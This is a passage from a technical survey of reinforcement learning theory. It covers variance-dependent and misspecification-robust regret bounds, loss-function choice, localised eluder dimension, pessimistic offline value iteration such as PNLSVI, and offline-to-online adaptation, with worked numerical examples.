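If the agent learns the noise level at the start of each round, Jia and colleagues achieve a regret bound of √(AΛ·log N) + dim·log N. Their algorithm chooses only among actions that are optimal for some function in the confidence set. If the functions in the set differ substantially on one of these actions, the algorithm takes that action to shrink the set. Otherwise it randomises, favouring actions with high estimated rewards.

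When the noise may depend on the chosen action, as in an MDP, the lower bound rises to √(dim·Λ) + dim, if this is below √(AK). Having few actions then no longer reduces the variance term. Jia and colleagues' best upper bound for this case is dim·√(Λ·log N) + dim·log N. MQL-UCB's leading term avoids the extra factor of √dim, but its function class must also contain expected squares, which Jia and colleagues do not assume.

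### Filtering the data instead of weighting them

Pacchiano (2025), in *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation*, obtains the same upper bound in a different way. The problem with ordinary least squares is again that the M term in Freedman's inequality keeps the squared radius proportional to the square of the largest reward.

Pacchiano's algorithm runs a separate regression for each of the thresholds τ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each regression uses only the observations for which the range of values allowed by the confidence set was at most τ at the time. The error at any of these points is then at most τ, which limits M. With rewards in [0,1] and variance at most σ², the squared radius after n rounds is

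(4τ + 16σ²)·log(nN/δ),

apart from a small adjustment to δ for the number of thresholds. For σ² = 0.0025 the factor in front of the logarithm is 4.04 at τ = 1 and 0.044 at τ = 1/1,024. The agent keeps only functions that belong to the confidence sets for all thresholds. The width term in VOQL's weights has a similar purpose, but it reduces the influence of uncertain observations gradually, whereas the filter excludes them.

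The filter also works without a class for expected squares. The sum of a fit's squared residuals estimates the total variance to within a constant factor and a logarithmic term. If every round has the same unknown variance σ², this estimate is enough to give regret of order σ√(dim·log N·K) + dim·log N. If the variances differ, the leading term becomes dim·√(Λ·log N). Pacchiano suspects that a sharper analysis could remove the extra √dim.

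Pacchiano expects the method to extend easily to reinforcement learning. But the bandit proof relies on labels that never change, so extending it to several steps would require something like the ordered bounds of VOQL or MQL-UCB.

### Changing the loss

Weights and filters both correct for weaknesses of squared loss. In *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024) study replacing squared loss with other loss functions. They begin with a one-step problem in which the agent sees the costs of all actions and then chooses a policy.

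In one of their examples, nearly all of the 10,000 samples come from a common context, and a rare context appears about once. In the common context, the first action costs 1 with probability 1/80,000, and the second always costs 0.00125. In the rare context, the first action costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The function class contains the true cost function and a wrong one, which predicts a cost for the first action of 0 in the rare context and 0.0025 in the common one. Both functions predict the same cost for the second action.

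If the rare context appears once and the coin shows 0, the true function has a squared error of 0.25 on that sample. The wrong function's squared errors on all the other samples total about 0.06, so least squares selects it, and the agent takes the higher-cost action almost every time. This happens with probability at least 0.1.

Binary cross-entropy avoids the mistake. For a cost y and a prediction f, this loss is −y·log f − (1−y)·log(1−f). If all the common costs are 0, the total loss is about 25 for the wrong function and 0.8 for the true one. Inverse-variance weights would also work, but the agent would have to know or estimate the variances.

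Minimising cross-entropy still estimates a mean, so it needs no larger function class. It yields first-order bounds but not second-order ones. Suppose one action always has cost 1/2 and the other's cost is a coin flip with a slightly higher mean. The best action's cost has no variance, yet for some two-function classes cross-entropy minimisation picks the wrong action with probability at least 1/4 and has excess cost of order 1/√n after n samples.

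Maximum likelihood does yield second-order bounds. Each candidate now assigns a whole distribution of costs to every pair, and the fit minimises the negative log-likelihood of the data. The proof rests on an inequality for any two distributions p and q on [0,1]:

|mean(p) − mean(q)| ≤ 6σ(p)·h(p,q) + 8h²(p,q),

where σ(p) is the standard deviation and h is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. With P candidates, n samples determine h² to within order log P/n. The error in the mean is therefore of order σ√(log P/n) + log P/n, and the agent never has to estimate a variance. The confidence set contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the best one.

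The distributional approach requires a stronger assumption than MQL-UCB. In the two-step example, the class must contain the distribution that gives 0.8 with probability 3/4 and 0.3 otherwise, whereas MQL-UCB needs only its mean and mean square. With several steps, the class must also contain the return distributions that backups produce. Wang and colleagues argue that neural networks seem to approximate such distributions well, since distributional methods often perform better in practice.

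| Method | What the class must contain | What the bound adapts to | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted squared loss (MQL-UCB) | Backups of all value functions, and expected squares | Variance | One step at a time, with a bonus oracle |
| Filtered squared loss | Mean rewards | Variance, with an extra √dim if it changes | Search over a confidence set, one-step problems only |
| Cross-entropy | Backups of functions in the class | Small cost | Joint search over all steps |
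| Maximum likelihood | Whole return distributions | Variance and small cost | Joint search over all steps |

The joint search is NP-hard in general. Wang and colleagues avoid it by fitting one step at a time, which is possible when the agent also has a suitable dataset from earlier interactions.

For contextual bandits, the likelihood-based bound is √(dim·Λ·log P) + dim·log P. Its lower-order term is linear in the dimension, while MQL-UCB's is at least quadratic. Jia and colleagues prove that the likelihood-based bound's dependence on dim and Λ cannot be improved in general, even when there are few actions.

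### The eluder dimension near the true function

A small-cost bound has the form √(K·c*·Γ), where c* is the expected cost of the best action and Γ contains the eluder dimension. If the dimension is large exactly when c* is small, the bound loses the benefit of a small c*.

*Eluder dimension*, the January 2026 paper that generalises GOLF, shows how this can happen in generalised linear models. In the logistic model, the expected cost is 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u is a linear function of the features with values between −S and S. The best action's expected cost can therefore be as low as about e^(−S), which for S = 7 is one failure in about 1,100 trials. When S is large, the curve is almost flat over much of its range, like the ReLU neuron with a high threshold. Observations in the flat part barely distinguish the candidates, so there can be many more surprises.

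The paper proves that the eluder dimension of this class can grow exponentially with S, given enough features. The exponential factor in the theorem is at most e^(S/40), which is much too small to offset e^(−S), so the theorem does not establish the paper's conclusion that this growth completely cancels the benefit of a small c*. The full cancellation comes from the upper bounds used in existing analyses, which contain a factor κ of order e^S to account for the flatness of the curve.

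The solution is to measure the dimension only near the true function. A candidate's excess loss is its expected loss minus that of the true function. In an eluder sequence at scale ω, each new point has a candidate whose excess loss exceeds ω at that point but totals at most ω over the earlier points. The global dimension covers all scales above a small ε, and the localised one covers only those up to some σ. At a coarse scale, even a badly wrong prediction in the flat part may have too little excess loss to count. At scales below about e^(−S), such a prediction does count, and the localised dimension is only of order d·log(1 + S²/ε).

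The agent still has to rule out the distant candidates, but this adds to the regret only once. For the logistic model, the factor e^S moves from the leading term of the regret to a term that grows only logarithmically with K. This term is so large that, if c* is about e^(−S), the leading term exceeds it only after more than e^(3S) rounds, which is over a billion for S = 7.

The same idea gives the first small-cost bound without κ in its leading term for reinforcement learning with bounded total cost. The earlier bounds based on cross-entropy and maximum likelihood use the global dimension, so κ can appear in their leading terms.

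## What happens when the function class is only approximately right

The regret bounds so far assume that the function class contains the relevant Bellman backups. A class chosen in advance will usually only approximate them. Some loss is then unavoidable, but its size also depends on how the agent weights its data.

### Three sources of error

Suppose the function class does not contain Q*, but its best member is within ε of Q* at every state-action pair. An agent that knew this function and acted greedily on it would lose at most 2ε per step, because the function's value can be up to ε too high for the chosen action and up to ε too low for the best one.

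The class may also fail to contain the backups that serve as regression targets. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance, over all relevant value functions V, between the backup of V and the nearest function in the class. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* defines it for a fixed policy and functions that depend on the state only through a numerical score. The error is then zero exactly when the distribution of the next score depends only on the current score. Suppose two states both have score 0.5, but under the policy one leads to a state with score 0.2 and the other to a state with score 0.8. Any function of the current score takes the same value at both states, so as a prediction of the next score it is off by at least 0.3 for one of them.

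That paper measures the error as a root mean square over the data. If the error is 0.1 at one per cent of the states and zero elsewhere, the root mean square is only 0.01. VOQL's analysis uses the largest error instead, because the agent's choices determine which state-action pairs it visits.

A class can contain Q* and still have a large inherent Bellman error, for example when adding one function to a complete class breaks completeness. A small inherent Bellman error, however, limits how far the class can be from Q*. If the class approximates the backup of every value function to within ε, it also approximates Q* to within ε, since Q* is the backup of V*. If it approximates only the backups of its own members, the errors can add up over the H steps, and the nearest function to Q* at step 1 may be Hε away.

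The last source of error is discretisation. VOQL runs its regressions over a finite cover of the linear class, so even an exactly linear MDP has an error equal to the covering radius. Making this error much smaller increases log N only modestly. With ten features and weights of norm at most 1, shrinking the radius from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹³ raises log N from about 69 to about 299, ignoring constants. Agarwal and colleagues add that a covering argument inside the proof would let the agent run its regressions on the original class.

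### How much completeness each algorithm needs

GOLF builds its labels from members of the class, so the class at step h, or the separate helper class, needs to contain only the backups of the candidates at step h+1. If there are 1,000 candidates, that is at most 1,000 backups. F-LSVI and VOQL use bonuses, so they need the class to contain the backups of all value functions with values in [0,1].

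In the two-step example, a value function assigns value x to state B and value y to state C. Its backup is 0.2 + x for going left and 0.75y + 0.25x for going right. Approximating all such backups to within 0.01 takes about 1,900 functions, which is manageable. However, this number can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states unless the transitions share some structure.

VOQL also requires the class to contain second moments. Agarwal and colleagues call a class ε-complete if, for every V with values in [0,1], it has one function within ε of E[r + V(s′) | s,a] and another within ε of E[(r + V(s′))² | s,a], at every state-action pair. They also assume that the class has a function within ε of Q*, which already follows from the first condition.

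In a small table, the second moments add only a few thousand functions. They are more of a problem for linear classes, which generally don't contain them. Such a class could include all products of two features, but this would raise the number of features from d to order d², and VOQL's leading term from d√(HK) to d²√(HK).

Agarwal and colleagues note that their result for linear MDPs requires only ε-completeness of the linear class, which they relate to the weaker condition of low inherent Bellman error. But ε-completeness is not much weaker than assuming linear transitions. If V is 1 at a single next state and 0 elsewhere, its backup minus the backup of the zero function is the probability of reaching that state. Both backups are within ε of a linear function, so every transition probability is within 2ε of a linear function. Low inherent Bellman error does not imply this, because it concerns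 only value functions that come from the class.

### How ε enters VOQL's radius

When completeness is only approximate, the target m = TₕV̂ may lie outside the class. The confidence set then has to contain a function f̄ in the class that is within ε of m. Write Δᵢ for f̂(zᵢ) − f̄(zᵢ) and S for the sum of Δᵢ²/σ̄ᵢ². Since f̂ fits the labels at least as well as f̄ does,

S ≤ 2 Σ Δᵢ·(noise in label i)/σ̄ᵢ² + 2 Σ Δᵢ·(m(zᵢ) − f̄(zᵢ))/σ̄ᵢ².

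The noise sum is the same as in the proof for exact completeness. The other sum comes from bias, and its terms need not average to zero. Agarwal and colleagues bound Δᵢ by the range L of the functions, the bias by ε and every weight by 1/α². With their constants, the bias sum is at most 4kLε/α² after k episodes. Half of S cancels against the noise bound, so the squared radius has to grow by twice that, 8kLε/α².

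VOQL sets α² = 1/(KH). With L = 1, the added term reaches 8K²Hε in the last episode, which is 8 × 10¹³·ε for K = 10⁶ and H = 10. An error of ε = 10⁻¹³ adds 8 to the squared radius, which is small compared with the 584 that the simplified formula gives for 1,000 functions. An error of ε = 10⁻⁶ adds 80 million. With that larger error, the bound on the regression error at a state-action pair is about 0.45 even if the agent has visited the pair in all million episodes with σ̄² = 0.0025.

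The unweighted confidence sets for U⁺, L and the squared labels are much less sensitive. Their squared radii grow by only 20kLε or 32kLε, which is at most 32 for an error of one in a million.

This difference comes from the floor on the weights. Weighted regression treats an observation with σ̄² = 10⁻⁷ as accurate to about 0.0003, because the weights account only for noise. If the class is off by 0.0001 at that pair, the bias can add as much as 0.1 to the weighted squared distance between m and f̄. A million such observations can add as much as 100,000, and the sum grows with more of them. Since a single radius applies to all pairs at a step, a small bias at precisely observed pairs also loosens the bounds at noisy ones.

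The larger radius carries over to the regret. Leaving out logarithms of K, H and 1/δ, the bound becomes

√(log N + K²Hε)·√(dim(F)·HK) + (log N + K²Hε)·dim(F)·log²(N·N_b)·H⁵.

For any fixed ε above zero, the last term eventually grows like K², although regret can never exceed K. With K = 10⁶ and H = 10, that term alone makes the bound uninformative unless ε is below 10⁻¹², even ignoring the dimension and the logarithms. The theorem is therefore useful for discretisation error, which the agent can make arbitrarily small, but is of almost no use when the class is wrong by a fixed amount.

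Even for discretisation, the covering radius has to be small enough. The theorem for linear MDPs requires only a radius of at most 1/(8HK), which would allow K²Hε to be as large as K/8. A radius of order 1/(K²H) meets this condition and gives the claimed regret.

### Two changes that make the radius less sensitive

Bounding the bias term more carefully and raising the floor can both reduce the sensitivity. Neither change is in the VOQL paper, and the calculation here covers only the radius.

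Bounding Δᵢ by its largest possible value is wasteful, because the fit is usually close to f̄. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias term is at most

2·√(Σ (m(zᵢ) − f̄(zᵢ))²/σ̄ᵢ²)·√S ≤ 2·√(Kε²/α²)·√S.

The simplified proof for exact completeness ended with S ≤ (4√A + 6)·√S + 2, where A = log(N²/δ). With the bias included, the radius becomes

β = 4√A + 7 + 2ε√K/α.

The square of the new part is 4Kε²/α², so ε now appears squared.

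Raising the floor to α² = 1/H also helps and still keeps the total of σ̄² at order K. The table gives the added term for each combination and the ε at which that term reaches 1 when K = 10⁶ and H = 10.

| Bound on the bias term | α² = 1/(KH) | α² = 1/H |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible difference | 8K²Hε; reaches 1 at about 10⁻¹⁴ | 8KHε; reaches 1 at about 10⁻⁸ |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 4K²Hε²; reaches 1 at about 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4KHε²; reaches 1 at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

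With both changes, an error of ε = 10⁻⁴ adds 0.6 to a radius of about 24. Multiplying the new part of the radius by √(dim(F)·HK), as in the leading term, gives extra regret of order √dim(F)·H·Kε. For a dimension of 10 and H = 10, this is about 0.003 per episode, ignoring constants. A full regret bound would need more work, because the unweighted sets also need the Cauchy–Schwarz step (at this ε their published terms are 2,000 and 3,200) and the threshold for acting on U⁺ depends on the radius.

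With the higher floor, the regret bound no longer improves when the variance is low. An agent that knows ε could compromise by setting α² = 4Kε², which keeps the square of the bias part at 1. For ε = 10⁻⁵ and the same K and H, this floor adds at most 4,000 to the total of σ̄², whereas a floor of 1/H can add a million.

LSVI-UCB++ already has a floor of 1/H, which is a million times higher than VOQL's when K = 10⁶. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* analyses a version that also adds 1/H to the variance estimate itself. That analysis assumes exactly linear transitions, so it does not establish how well the algorithm tolerates bias.

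### Why some loss proportional to Kε is unavoidable

Suppose two actions are worth 0.50 and 0.51, but every function in the class gives them the same value. The best function is then off by ε = 0.005 at each action. If the agent chooses the worse action, it loses 0.01, or 2ε, in each of K episodes, and more data for the same regression will not help. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call a bias of order Kε unavoidable in general for this kind of reason, and attribute the point to Zanette and colleagues' 2020 work on inherent Bellman error.

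With two actions, the agent could ignore the class and compare average rewards, but it cannot do this with a very large number of actions. Du and colleagues (2020) use this in a construction that works as follows. Suppose one of a million actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. In about 11,000 dimensions, a million unit vectors can be nearly perpendicular, with every pairwise inner product at most 0.1 in absolute value. If these vectors are the actions' features, the linear function whose weights equal the rewarded action's features predicts 1 for that action and between -0.1 and 0.1 for any other, so the class is accurate to within 0.1. But trying an unrewarded action gives no information about which of the others is rewarded, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average to find the reward.

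If the reward is 0.01 instead of 1, the class is accurate to within 0.001, and the agent loses ten times this error in each round until it finds the action. In general, with n actions and d features, the loss per round can be about

ε·√((d − 1)/(8 log n)).

The number of actions can be exponential in the number of features, d. With d = 1,000, a reward of 2ε can be hidden among more than 10¹³ actions, so the regret is about 2εK for any realistic number of episodes K.

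Du and colleagues use the same idea for longer episodes. In their example, twenty binary choices lead to about a million end states, only one of which gives a reward. Q* is again within 0.1 of a linear function of about 11,000 features, but the agent needs a number of episodes exponential in H. This tree is far from satisfying ε-completeness, because every action leads to a different state. The one-step problem has no later values to back up, so it does satisfy ε-completeness, and its lower bound also applies to VOQL's setting.

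In a 2019 comment on the preprint, Van Roy and Dong replied that the hardness disappears when the error is small enough relative to the number of features, so an imperfect class can still be useful. In the one-step construction, ε is the reward times the largest inner product between two feature vectors. If that inner product is below 1/√(2d), there can be at most 2d such vectors, and the agent can try them all. With 11,000 features and a reward of 1, this happens once ε is below about 0.007.

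Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) made the positive side precise for linear bandits, with regret of order √(dK·log n) + √d·Kε up to logarithmic factors. Their agent spreads its observations over a small set of well-chosen actions. Let p(b) be the share of observations on action b, let G be the average of φ(b)φ(b)ᵀ under these shares, and let e(b) be the error of the best linear function at b. The bias of the least-squares fit at an action a, relative to that best function, is

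Σ p(b)·φ(a)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b)·e(b) ≤ ε·√(φ(a)ᵀG⁻¹φ(a)).

The bound again follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that some choice of shares keeps the square root at or below √d for every action. With those shares, the bias is at most √d·ε, which matches the hidden-reward example up to a logarithmic factor. The modified VOQL radius gives a term of the same order when H = 1.

### Results from 2026

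Several papers from 2026 obtain a term linear in the error under different assumptions. Liang and colleagues study problems in which all randomness comes from outside, such as customer demand that does not depend on how much stock the agent orders. The agent knows how demand and orders determine the next stock level and the reward, so it can use one observed demand sequence to evaluate any policy. It therefore needs no exploration bonus. The inherent Bellman error ε adds regret of order

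(H/√λ₀)·Kε,

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features of the states used in the regression. If these states cover some feature direction poorly, the bias grows. For λ₀ = 0.01 the term is ten times as large as for λ₀ = 1.

*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) studies contextual bandits and assumes that some function in the class is within √B of the true reward for every context and action. This approximation error adds √B to the regret of each round. It also affects the estimation error, where the analysis replaces the regression's squared error with twice that error plus 2B.

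A changing environment can also be treated as a form of misspecification. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) approximates the changing rewards within a block of rounds by a single linear function. If this function is off by at most ε̄, the approximation adds at most 2ε̄n to the regret over n rounds. Shorter blocks reduce ε̄, but the agent must learn a new function more often.

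*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) obtains a term quadratic in the error. The objective penalizes the agent for departing from a given reference policy, as is common when developers fine-tune language models. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy, divided by a constant η. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(ηQ*). A small error in Q* therefore changes the policy only slightly, and because the objective is flat near its maximum, the resulting loss is second order. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the agent from the best action to a worse one.

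The analysis assumes a known bound ζ on the error of the backups that arise as the algorithm runs, which is a weaker assumption than a bound for every value function. The misspecification term is ηKζ² for contextual bandits and ηH³Kζ² for episodes of H steps. With ζ = 0.01 and η = 10, the bandit term is 0.001 per round. With η = 1,000, where the penalty is weak, it is 0.1, which is ten times ζ.

The bandit bound appears to lack a factor of the dimension. In the hidden-reward example with n actions, a reward of 1, a uniform reference policy and η = 2 log n, the optimal policy achieves about 1/2 per round after the penalty, while an agent that has not found the rewarded action achieves almost nothing. Yet ηζ² is of order (log n)²/d, which is negligible when d is much larger than (log n)². The rest of the bound grows only logarithmically with K, so it cannot account for this gap when n is large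 enough.

The likely cause is that the bonus is too small. The analysis requires the constant λ in the width to be at least of order Kζ², so the usual error bound D·√(β² + λ) is at least of order D·ζ√K. The algorithm's bonus is only of order D·√(log N) + ζ. A larger bonus would repair the argument, but the misspecification term would then be of order η·dim·Kζ². The bound for longer episodes has the same problem because it uses the same parameters and includes the bandit as the case H = 1.

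Both VOQL and the algorithms of Hong and colleagues need a bound on the error as input. If the bound is too small, the confidence sets may exclude their targets, and if it is too large, the bonuses stay high for longer than necessary. When the error is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running a copy of the algorithm for each of several candidate values, spaced by a constant factor, and using a model-selection method to choose among the copies. This adds to the regret by an amount they do not work out.

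## Pessimistic bounds when the data are fixed

Suppose an agent has tried action A 10,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and action B four times, with an average of 0.8. If the average of n trials is within 1/√n of the true mean, A's true mean is between 0.59 and 0.61, and B's is between 0.3 and 1, the largest possible reward. A has the higher lower bound, although B has the higher upper bound.

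An agent that can collect more data should try B. If B is really worth 0.4, each trial loses 0.2, but B's upper bound falls below A's after at most about 90 trials, so the total loss is at most about 18. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to choose a policy using only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or driving logs. If it picks B and B is worth 0.4, it loses 0.2 every time someone uses the policy, and no new data correct the mistake. Picking A guarantees at least 0.59. B could still be the better choice, since it could be worth 0.8, but four trials are too few to tell.

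Pessimism means choosing the action with the highest lower bound. The value of the chosen action is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best action. The loss is therefore at most twice the error bound of the best action. If A is best, the agent loses at most 0.02, however little data it has on the alternatives. Under optimism, the loss is at most twice the error bound of the chosen action, which could be almost any size in a fixed dataset.

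Choosing the action with the highest average is also risky. Suppose that besides A there are 100 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the dataset contains four trials of each. With probability 99.8%, at least one of these actions has a reward of 1 in all four trials, so the agent prefers it to A. Each average is unbiased, but taking the maximum favours actions that were lucky. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this effect spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* The lower bound on a lucky action's value is only 0.5, so a pessimistic agent still chooses A.

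### The loss along the best policy's path

For problems with several steps, Jin, Yang and Wang use pessimistic value iteration. The agent computes lower bounds backwards from the last step, by the induction described earlier for L, and at each step takes the action with the highest lower bound.

Their analysis applies to any estimate Q̂, with V̂ as its maximum over actions and π̂ as its greedy policy. Define the shortfall at a state-action pair as

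ιₕ(z) = (TₕV̂ₕ₊₁)(z) − Q̂ₕ(z).

In any state, V̂ₕ(s) is at least Q̂ₕ at the best policy's action. The difference V* − V̂ is therefore at most its expected value at the next state plus the shortfall at that action. For π̂ there is an equality, because V̂ₕ(s) is exactly Q̂ₕ at the action π̂ takes. V̂ − V^π̂ equals its expected value at the next state minus the shortfall. Following both relations to the last step and adding them gives

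V₁*(s₁) − V₁^π̂(s₁) ≤ Σ E_π\*[ιₕ(zₕ)] − Σ E_π̂[ιₕ(zₕ)],

where the first expectation follows the best policy and the second follows π̂. If b bounds the regression error, the loss depends on the estimate as follows.

| Estimate | Shortfall | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fit plus b (optimism) | Between −2b and 0 | 2b, summed along the agent's path |
| Fit alone | Between −b and b | b, summed along both paths |
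| Fit minus b (pessimism) | Between 0 and 2b | 2b, summed along the best policy's path |

An online agent collects data along its own path, so the bonuses there shrink. When the data are fixed, the path of π̂ may include state-action pairs that are missing from the dataset. The best policy's path does not depend on the data, so noise that inflates value estimates cannot divert it to such pairs.

In the two-step example, the best policy goes right and takes the better action in C or B. Suppose the bonus is 0.01 for going right, 0.02 for the better action in C, 0.04 for the better action in B, and 1 for the other actions, which nobody has tried. The loss is at most 2 × (0.01 + 3/4 × 0.02 + 1/4 × 0.04) = 0.07. The dataset needs no examples of going left.

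The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one. If the dataset misses part of the best policy's path, the agent still does nearly as well as any policy whose path the dataset covers. Because the shortfall is never negative, L₁(s₁) is also a lower bound on the value of π̂, so the agent has a guarantee on the new policy's performance before anyone uses it.

For linear MDPs, the bonus is LSVI-UCB's elliptical bonus, with β of order d. If a share c of the K episodes follow the best policy, the expected elliptical norm along its path is at most about √(d/(cK)) at each step, so the total loss is of order d^(3/2)·H/√(cK). This equals LSVI-UCB's bound on average regret when c = 1 and is ten times as large when c = 0.01. Jin, Yang and Wang prove that no algorithm can improve on their path-dependent bound by more than factors of d and H.

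### How much the data must cover

The bound assumes only that the rewards and next states in the dataset come from the environment under study. The data-collection policy may have changed over time. A coverage assumption is needed only to conclude that the loss is small.

Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, order the common assumptions about data coverage by strength. Uniform coverage requires the data-collecting policy to visit every reachable state-action pair with positive probability. Uniform concentrability limits how much more often any policy visits a pair than the data-collecting policy does. Single-policy coverage requires data only on the pairs that one optimal policy visits.

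Let p be the smallest visit probability under uniform coverage, and let C be the largest ratio between the best policy's visit probabilities and those of the data-collecting policy. When each step's reward is at most 1/H, the best possible worst-case losses in the tabular setting are of order

√(H/(Kp)) under uniform coverage and √(HSC/K) under single-policy coverage.

Suppose an expert and the best policy both visit ten states equally often, and the expert takes the better of two actions 99% of the time. Then p = 0.001 and C is about 1.01. For H = 10 and a loss of 0.01, the first formula requires 100 million episodes and the second about a million. The expert's rare mistakes make p small but hardly affect C. But under uniform coverage, the plain fit already achieves the best worst-case order, so pessimism matters most when coverage is partial.

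Yin and colleagues also give a variance-dependent bound for tabular pessimism. Its main term is

Σₕ Σ_z p\*(z)·√(Var[r + V\*(s′) | z]/(K·p(z))),

where p\*(z) and p(z) are the probabilities that the best policy and the data-collecting policy visit z at step h. If nothing in the environment is random, this term vanishes and the loss falls like 1/K instead of 1/√K. A high-variance pair adds little if the best policy rarely visits it or the dataset contains it often.

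### PNLSVI

Di, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Nonlinear Least-Squares Value Iteration for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, bring variance weighting to general function classes. Their algorithm, PNLSVI, requires the same form of completeness as VOQL, including expected squares, and a bonus oracle. It also assumes that a single policy collected all the data. The agent splits the dataset into two halves of K episodes each and proceeds as follows:

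1. On the first half, work backwards with unweighted regressions. At each step, fit f̄ to the labels r + L⁰(s′), where L⁰ is a rough lower bound, and fit ḡ to the squared labels. Subtract a bonus from f̄ to obtain L⁰ for the current step.
2. Estimate the variance as σ̂² = max{1/H², ḡ − f̄² − e}, where e is an allowance for error.
3. On the second half, work backwards again. Fit l̂ by regression to r + L(s′) with weights 1/σ̂².
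4. Set L to l̂ minus the bonus for the weighted set, keep it between 0 and 1, and choose the action with the largest L.

These steps need no further correction when completeness holds exactly. The formulas here assume total rewards of at most 1. Di and colleagues instead let the reward at each step reach 1, so they use a variance floor of 1.

VOQL adds its error allowance to the variance estimate, but PNLSVI subtracts it. Subtracting makes σ̂² at most the larger of 1/H² and the true variance of V\*(s′), so the final bound can use the true variance. Even though σ̂² may be an underestimate, its floor of 1/H² keeps the confidence set valid when the dataset is large. Once the total error is below 1/(2H²), the true variance is at most 2σ̂², so the squared radius has to grow only by a constant factor.

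The coverage assumption is that, for some κ > 0 and any two functions f and g in the class,

E[(f(z) − g(z))²] ≥ κ · max over z of (f(z) − g(z))²,

where the expectation follows the data-collecting policy. For a table, κ is the smallest visit probability. For linear functions, the usual assumption is that the average of φφᵀ has smallest eigenvalue at least κ, which is stronger. Suppose the dataset contains two pairs equally often, with features (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). The smallest eigenvalue is 0.00005, but κ is 1/2 because the function values at the two pairs can vary independently.

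Under this assumption, K independent episodes constrain the functions at every state-action pair, including pairs not in the dataset. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over pairs of functions show that the sum of (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² is at least half its expected value, so the squared unweighted width is at most 2/(Kκ) everywhere. With κ = 0.05 and a million episodes, the width is at most 0.0063.

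This removes two of the four terms in VOQL's weights. The width term is unnecessary because the width is small everywhere, and the gap term because L is close to V\* in every state. As in VOQL, splitting the noise keeps the radius at order √(log N), and N_b affects only the minimum size of the dataset.

The theorem bounds the loss by order

√(log N) · Σₕ E_π\*[D(zₕ)],

where D is the width weighted by the true variances, with the same floor. The bound contains no eluder dimension, because the agent does not explore and the proof has no surprises to count.

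The theorem requires K to be at least of order H⁶·log(N·N_b)/κ². With 1,000 functions, a million bonuses, H = 10 and κ = 0.05, that is about 8 billion episodes, ignoring constants. With that many episodes, the rough bound from the first half already limits the loss to order √κ/H², or about 0.002. The theorem therefore shows a benefit from weighting only for users who need a smaller loss than that. The floor also keeps the bound at order 1/√K in deterministic environments, where the tabular bound falls like 1/K.

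### Linear models and independent data

For linear MDPs, the sum in PNLSVI's bound becomes √d times a sum of weighted elliptical norms. According to Di and colleagues, this matches a lower bound proved in 2023 by Xiong and colleagues, who also gave a linear algorithm that uses the same noise split. If a fixed share of the episodes follow the best policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the law of total variance give a bound of order d√(H/K). For d = H = 10, this is 32/√K, compared with 316/√K for unweighted pessimistic value iteration. VOQL makes the same improvement online.

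An earlier analysis by Yin, Wang and Wang covered smooth functions of d parameters, but its bound had a factor of d where PNLSVI's has √d. Di and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise split.

Some earlier linear results avoid the union bound over value functions by assuming that the samples at different steps are independent. The estimate for step h+1 is then a fixed function in the regression at step h. Complete episodes do not satisfy this assumption, since the state that ends one step begins the next, but the agent can enforce it by using a separate group of episodes for each step. Jin, Yang and Wang mention such sample splitting as a way to improve the factor of d in β. Splitting reduces that factor to √d, but it leaves only K/H episodes for each regression, which makes the widths about √H times as large, so it helps only if d is larger than H. Online, even separate groups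 would not be independent, because the agent chooses its actions in one group using what it learned from the others.

Fixed data also remove the problem of outdated weights. PNLSVI computes every weight before the main regression and computes each label only once, so it needs neither an over-optimistic function nor upper bounds that never rise.

The variance-dependent guarantee of Di and colleagues requires uniform coverage, which removes much of the need for pessimism. Several methods for general function classes need only partial coverage, but the ones that Di and colleagues compare have worst-case guarantees, and most require harder optimisation. One of them, by Xie and colleagues, resembles GOLF but is pessimistic at the initial state, and it must search jointly over policies and Q-functions. Di and colleagues leave open whether a variance-dependent guarantee is possible for general classes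 under partial coverage.

### Improving an offline estimate through interaction

An agent may be able to collect some new data after offline training. *Provably Efficient Offline-to-Online Value Adaptation with General Function Approximation* (Li and Zhang, April 2026) studies an agent that starts with only a pretrained Q-function, Q_ref. The agent has no access to the original dataset and does not know how Q_ref was obtained.

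Their first result is that, for any ζ below 1/2, some linear MDPs still require order d²H/ε² episodes to reach an average loss of ε, even though Q_ref is within ζ of Q\* everywhere. This is the same order as without Q_ref. The construction resembles the chain of hidden signs behind the online lower bound. Q_ref is the optimal Q-function of an environment in which the signs have no effect, so it gives every action the same value and does not help the agent choose. The proof requires ε to be at most ζ/384, so for ζ = 0.1 it applies only to target losses below about 0.0003.

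Q_ref can help if its errors are large where they occur and the agent rarely encounters them. Li and Zhang assume that, at each state-action pair, Q_ref is either exactly right or wrong by at least ν. (They write β for this gap, but this report uses β for the radius.) They also assume that, at each step, every policy has probability at most ρ of visiting a pair where Q_ref is wrong.

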